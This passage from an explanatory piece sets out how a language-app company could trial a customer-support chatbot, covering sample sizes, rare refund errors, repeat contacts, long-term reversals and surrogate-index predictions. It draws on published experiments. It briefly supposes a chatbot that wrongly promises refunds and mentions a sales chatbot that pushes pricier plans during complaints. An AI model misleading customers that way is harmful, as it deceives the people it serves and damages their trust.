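If 10,000 different customers contact support each year, the company would need almost eight months to enrol 6,400 of them, then another six months to see whether the last ones stayed. A 10% holdout gives even less precise results. With 1,000 customers in the holdout and 9,000 outside it, the company could reliably detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more, so it could spot serious damage but not confirm a modest gain.

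Trials of this size are also poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose the old system makes a serious refund error with one customer in 1,000 and the new one with two. With 3,200 customers in each group, the company would expect about three errors from the old system and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need about 23,500 customers in each group to detect the difference with the same power. It makes more sense for staff to look for such errors directly than to wait for enough customers to be harmed. They can run difficult test conversations, check every refund the chatbot refuses or promises, and investigate individual complaints.

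### Measures for a support trial

Customers can be happier with support without getting more of their problems solved. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen support agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents could use, change or ignore the draft. On average, the assistant made service faster and raised customer ratings, but it did not significantly change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among agents who previously had the best ratings, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose.

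Human agents were still in charge in this experiment, so the results for a chatbot working alone could differ. But a company that looked only at average ratings would have missed the lack of progress on repeat contacts and the harm to its best agents' work.

The language app company should therefore track repeat contacts about the same problem, perhaps over a week. Repeat contacts can also fall because customers have given up, so staff should check a random sample of closed cases against the payment records and refund policy to see whether the answers were correct. The company should count complaints through every channel, including disputes customers raise with their banks, since an angry customer may not return to the chatbot.

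A live trial should also check for harm to people outside the group the model is meant to help. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a trial on a job-matching platform that compared recommendations designed to keep job seekers with recommendations designed to produce the most matches. The main outcome was user churn, but the researchers also tracked whether companies left. For the app, a chatbot that hands over more difficult cases might please customers but overwhelm support staff.

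### A trial of a retuned chatbot

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial of Ash, a mental health chatbot. The researchers trained a new version on a mixture of 26 predictions about users, such as whether they would gain an insight, complain or return within a week. For three weeks, about 6,700 users had the new version and a similar number had the existing one.

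The share of users who returned within seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version. Total active time per user was 3% lower, a difference that could be chance, and conversations were 19% shorter. A company that measured success by minutes of use would have seen no benefit. Returning within a week is only a proxy for benefit, since someone may return to a mental health chatbot because they feel worse. The researchers had planned to stop the trial if distress or complaints rose, and neither changed significantly.

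Zhu and colleagues analysed only one conversation per user when they compared behaviour, because users averaged more than eight conversations each and conversations with the same person aren't independent.

Before the trial, they used simulated users to screen different versions. They also compared simulated and live results for 43 pairs of chatbot strategies from 16 earlier experiments. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in seven-day return for 65% of the pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing. Among the 14 pairs where both the simulated and live differences were significant, it was right for 86%. Simulated customers may help the language app company discard bad versions, but they can't replace the trial.

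### When early results change

A change that looks profitable in a short trial can do harm later. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied this at Google in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. In short tests, showing more ads beside search results could appear to earn more money. But over several months, people's willingness to click changed with the quality of the ads they had seen, and showing too many poor ads taught them to ignore ads. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

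To separate this learning from the immediate effect, they showed two groups different ads for months, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference came from what people had learned. The app company could do the same by moving both groups to one chatbot at the end of a trial and comparing how readily they used it. If customers from one group went straight to a human, their earlier experience had probably damaged their trust.

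Complete reversals seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. The experts thought published work exaggerates how often the sign changes, because reversals make better stories. But they said reversals are more likely when a platform changes content quality, tries aggressively to raise revenue, or changes prices. For example, when Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group, activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

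A sales chatbot that promotes more expensive plans during complaints resembles an aggressive attempt to raise revenue, so the app company has more reason than most to worry about a reversal. Even without a reversal, the size of an effect can change a lot over time. In the Pandora experiment, listeners' long-run sensitivity to the number of ads was three times what a one-month trial would have suggested.

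The appeal of a friendly chatbot can also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to versions that tried to build a personal relationship, and others to versions that avoided it. On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging after the first conversation but only 4 points more after the twentieth. People did not rate these versions as more helpful. The conversations were scheduled, so the study can't show who would have kept using the chatbot by choice.

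Effects can also outlast the change that caused them. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that showed a random group of users clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the clips revealed an interest in celebrities, and the recommendation system then showed those users more of them. A company that retrains its tools on customer behaviour should therefore keep measuring after a trial ends.

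### Predicting the long-term result

The app company may not be able to wait six months for each decision. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to combine several early measures, called surrogates, into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Let Y be whether a subscriber is still paying after six months, S the early measures and x what the company knew beforehand. The surrogate index is

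E[Y | S = s, x],

the average outcome among past subscribers with the same early measures and characteristics. The company calculates the index for everyone in the trial and compares the averages of the two groups.

Suppose the only early measure is whether a subscriber practises in week four. In past data, 80% of those who did were still paying after six months, compared with 40% of those who didn't. In the trial, 55% of subscribers with the new chatbot practise in week four, compared with 50% of the others. The index averages 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.62 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, so the predicted gain in retention is 2 percentage points.

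The prediction is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the two groups in the trial are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second and most important is surrogacy, which means that among customers with the same S and x, Y is statistically independent of which chatbot they had. In practice, this usually requires that the chatbot affect retention only through the early measures. The assumption would be false if, for example, the chatbot wrongly told subscribers that they could claim a refund in month five, because they might keep practising in week four and leave in anger later. The company can't test this assumption until it has long-term outcomes from a trial.

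The third assumption is that early measures predict the outcome as well in the trial as they did in the past. If the new chatbot keeps reminding people to practise, some of those who do will be less keen than past subscribers who practised unprompted, and fewer than 80% of them will stay. The past relation may also not be causal, because people with more free time may both practise more and stay longer. If free time accounts for half of the 40-point gap, getting someone to practise raises retention by 20 points, and the gain is 1 point instead of 2.

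Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and used three other locations to learn the relation between early and later employment. Six quarters of early data were enough to closely estimate the programme's effect over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the long-term data.

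Results from business are also fairly good. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with measured effects at 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. That rate makes the method look better than it is if most changes had no clear effect at either time. Among changes with a significant benefit at 63 days, the index identified only 65% to 79%, depending on the figure used.

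The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' study warn against applying an index learned from one kind of change to another. They also found that complicated indexes often predicted no better than an early measurement of the outcome, such as using retention after two weeks to predict retention after two months. This approach works less well for the app, because a monthly subscriber may have no payment due during a two-week trial.

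### Discounts for newspaper subscribers

Yang and colleagues used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. Their first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. They chose 806 at random to pay $4.99 a week for eight weeks instead of $6.93. Subscribers with a higher predicted risk of leaving were more likely to get the discount, but nobody was certain to get it or to miss it.

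The researchers then recorded what each subscriber paid and which sections of the newspaper they read over the next six months. They used older subscribers' records to predict three-year revenue from these measures. To learn whom to target, they used a doubly robust method to estimate each person's predicted revenue with and without the discount. This method starts with a model's prediction for each action, offering or withholding the discount, and corrects it with the inverse-weighted errors on subscribers who received that action. They trained a classifier to choose the better action based on a subscriber's characteristics.

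The resulting policy gave the discount to 21% of subscribers. They included many at high risk of leaving but also some at very low risk, whom a policy based on churn risk would have missed. The predicted gain over three years, compared with giving nobody a discount, was $40 per subscriber (95% confidence interval $10 to $75).

After 18 months, Yang and colleagues checked the method by comparing a policy learned from six months of surrogates with one learned from the actual 18-month revenue. The surrogate-based policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, but the 95% confidence interval ran from $24 less to $5 more, so there may have been no difference. Policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not clearly beat giving nobody a discount.

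This is good evidence that a surrogate index can work for customer retention, but it is less precise than you would expect from the number of subscribers. The researchers evaluated the policies on a fifth of the sample, which presumably included only about 160 people who had received the discount. Like Ascarza, they didn't run the policies side by side.

A second experiment, in 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and tested six actions, including a thank-you email, a gift card and several discounts. The policy learned from it would give about a quarter of subscribers nothing, a quarter only the email, and most of the rest one of the two smallest discounts. Yang and colleagues projected from the surrogate index that the two experiments would together gain the newspaper $4–5 million over three years.

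The length of the early period mattered. An index based on only the first month did not clearly beat giving nobody a discount, probably because subscribers had not yet returned to full price. If the language app company offers complaining customers a free month, its early measures should run past the first full payment. It could then use the index to decide whether to expand the offer, and use the holdout group to check the prediction when the six-month results arrive.
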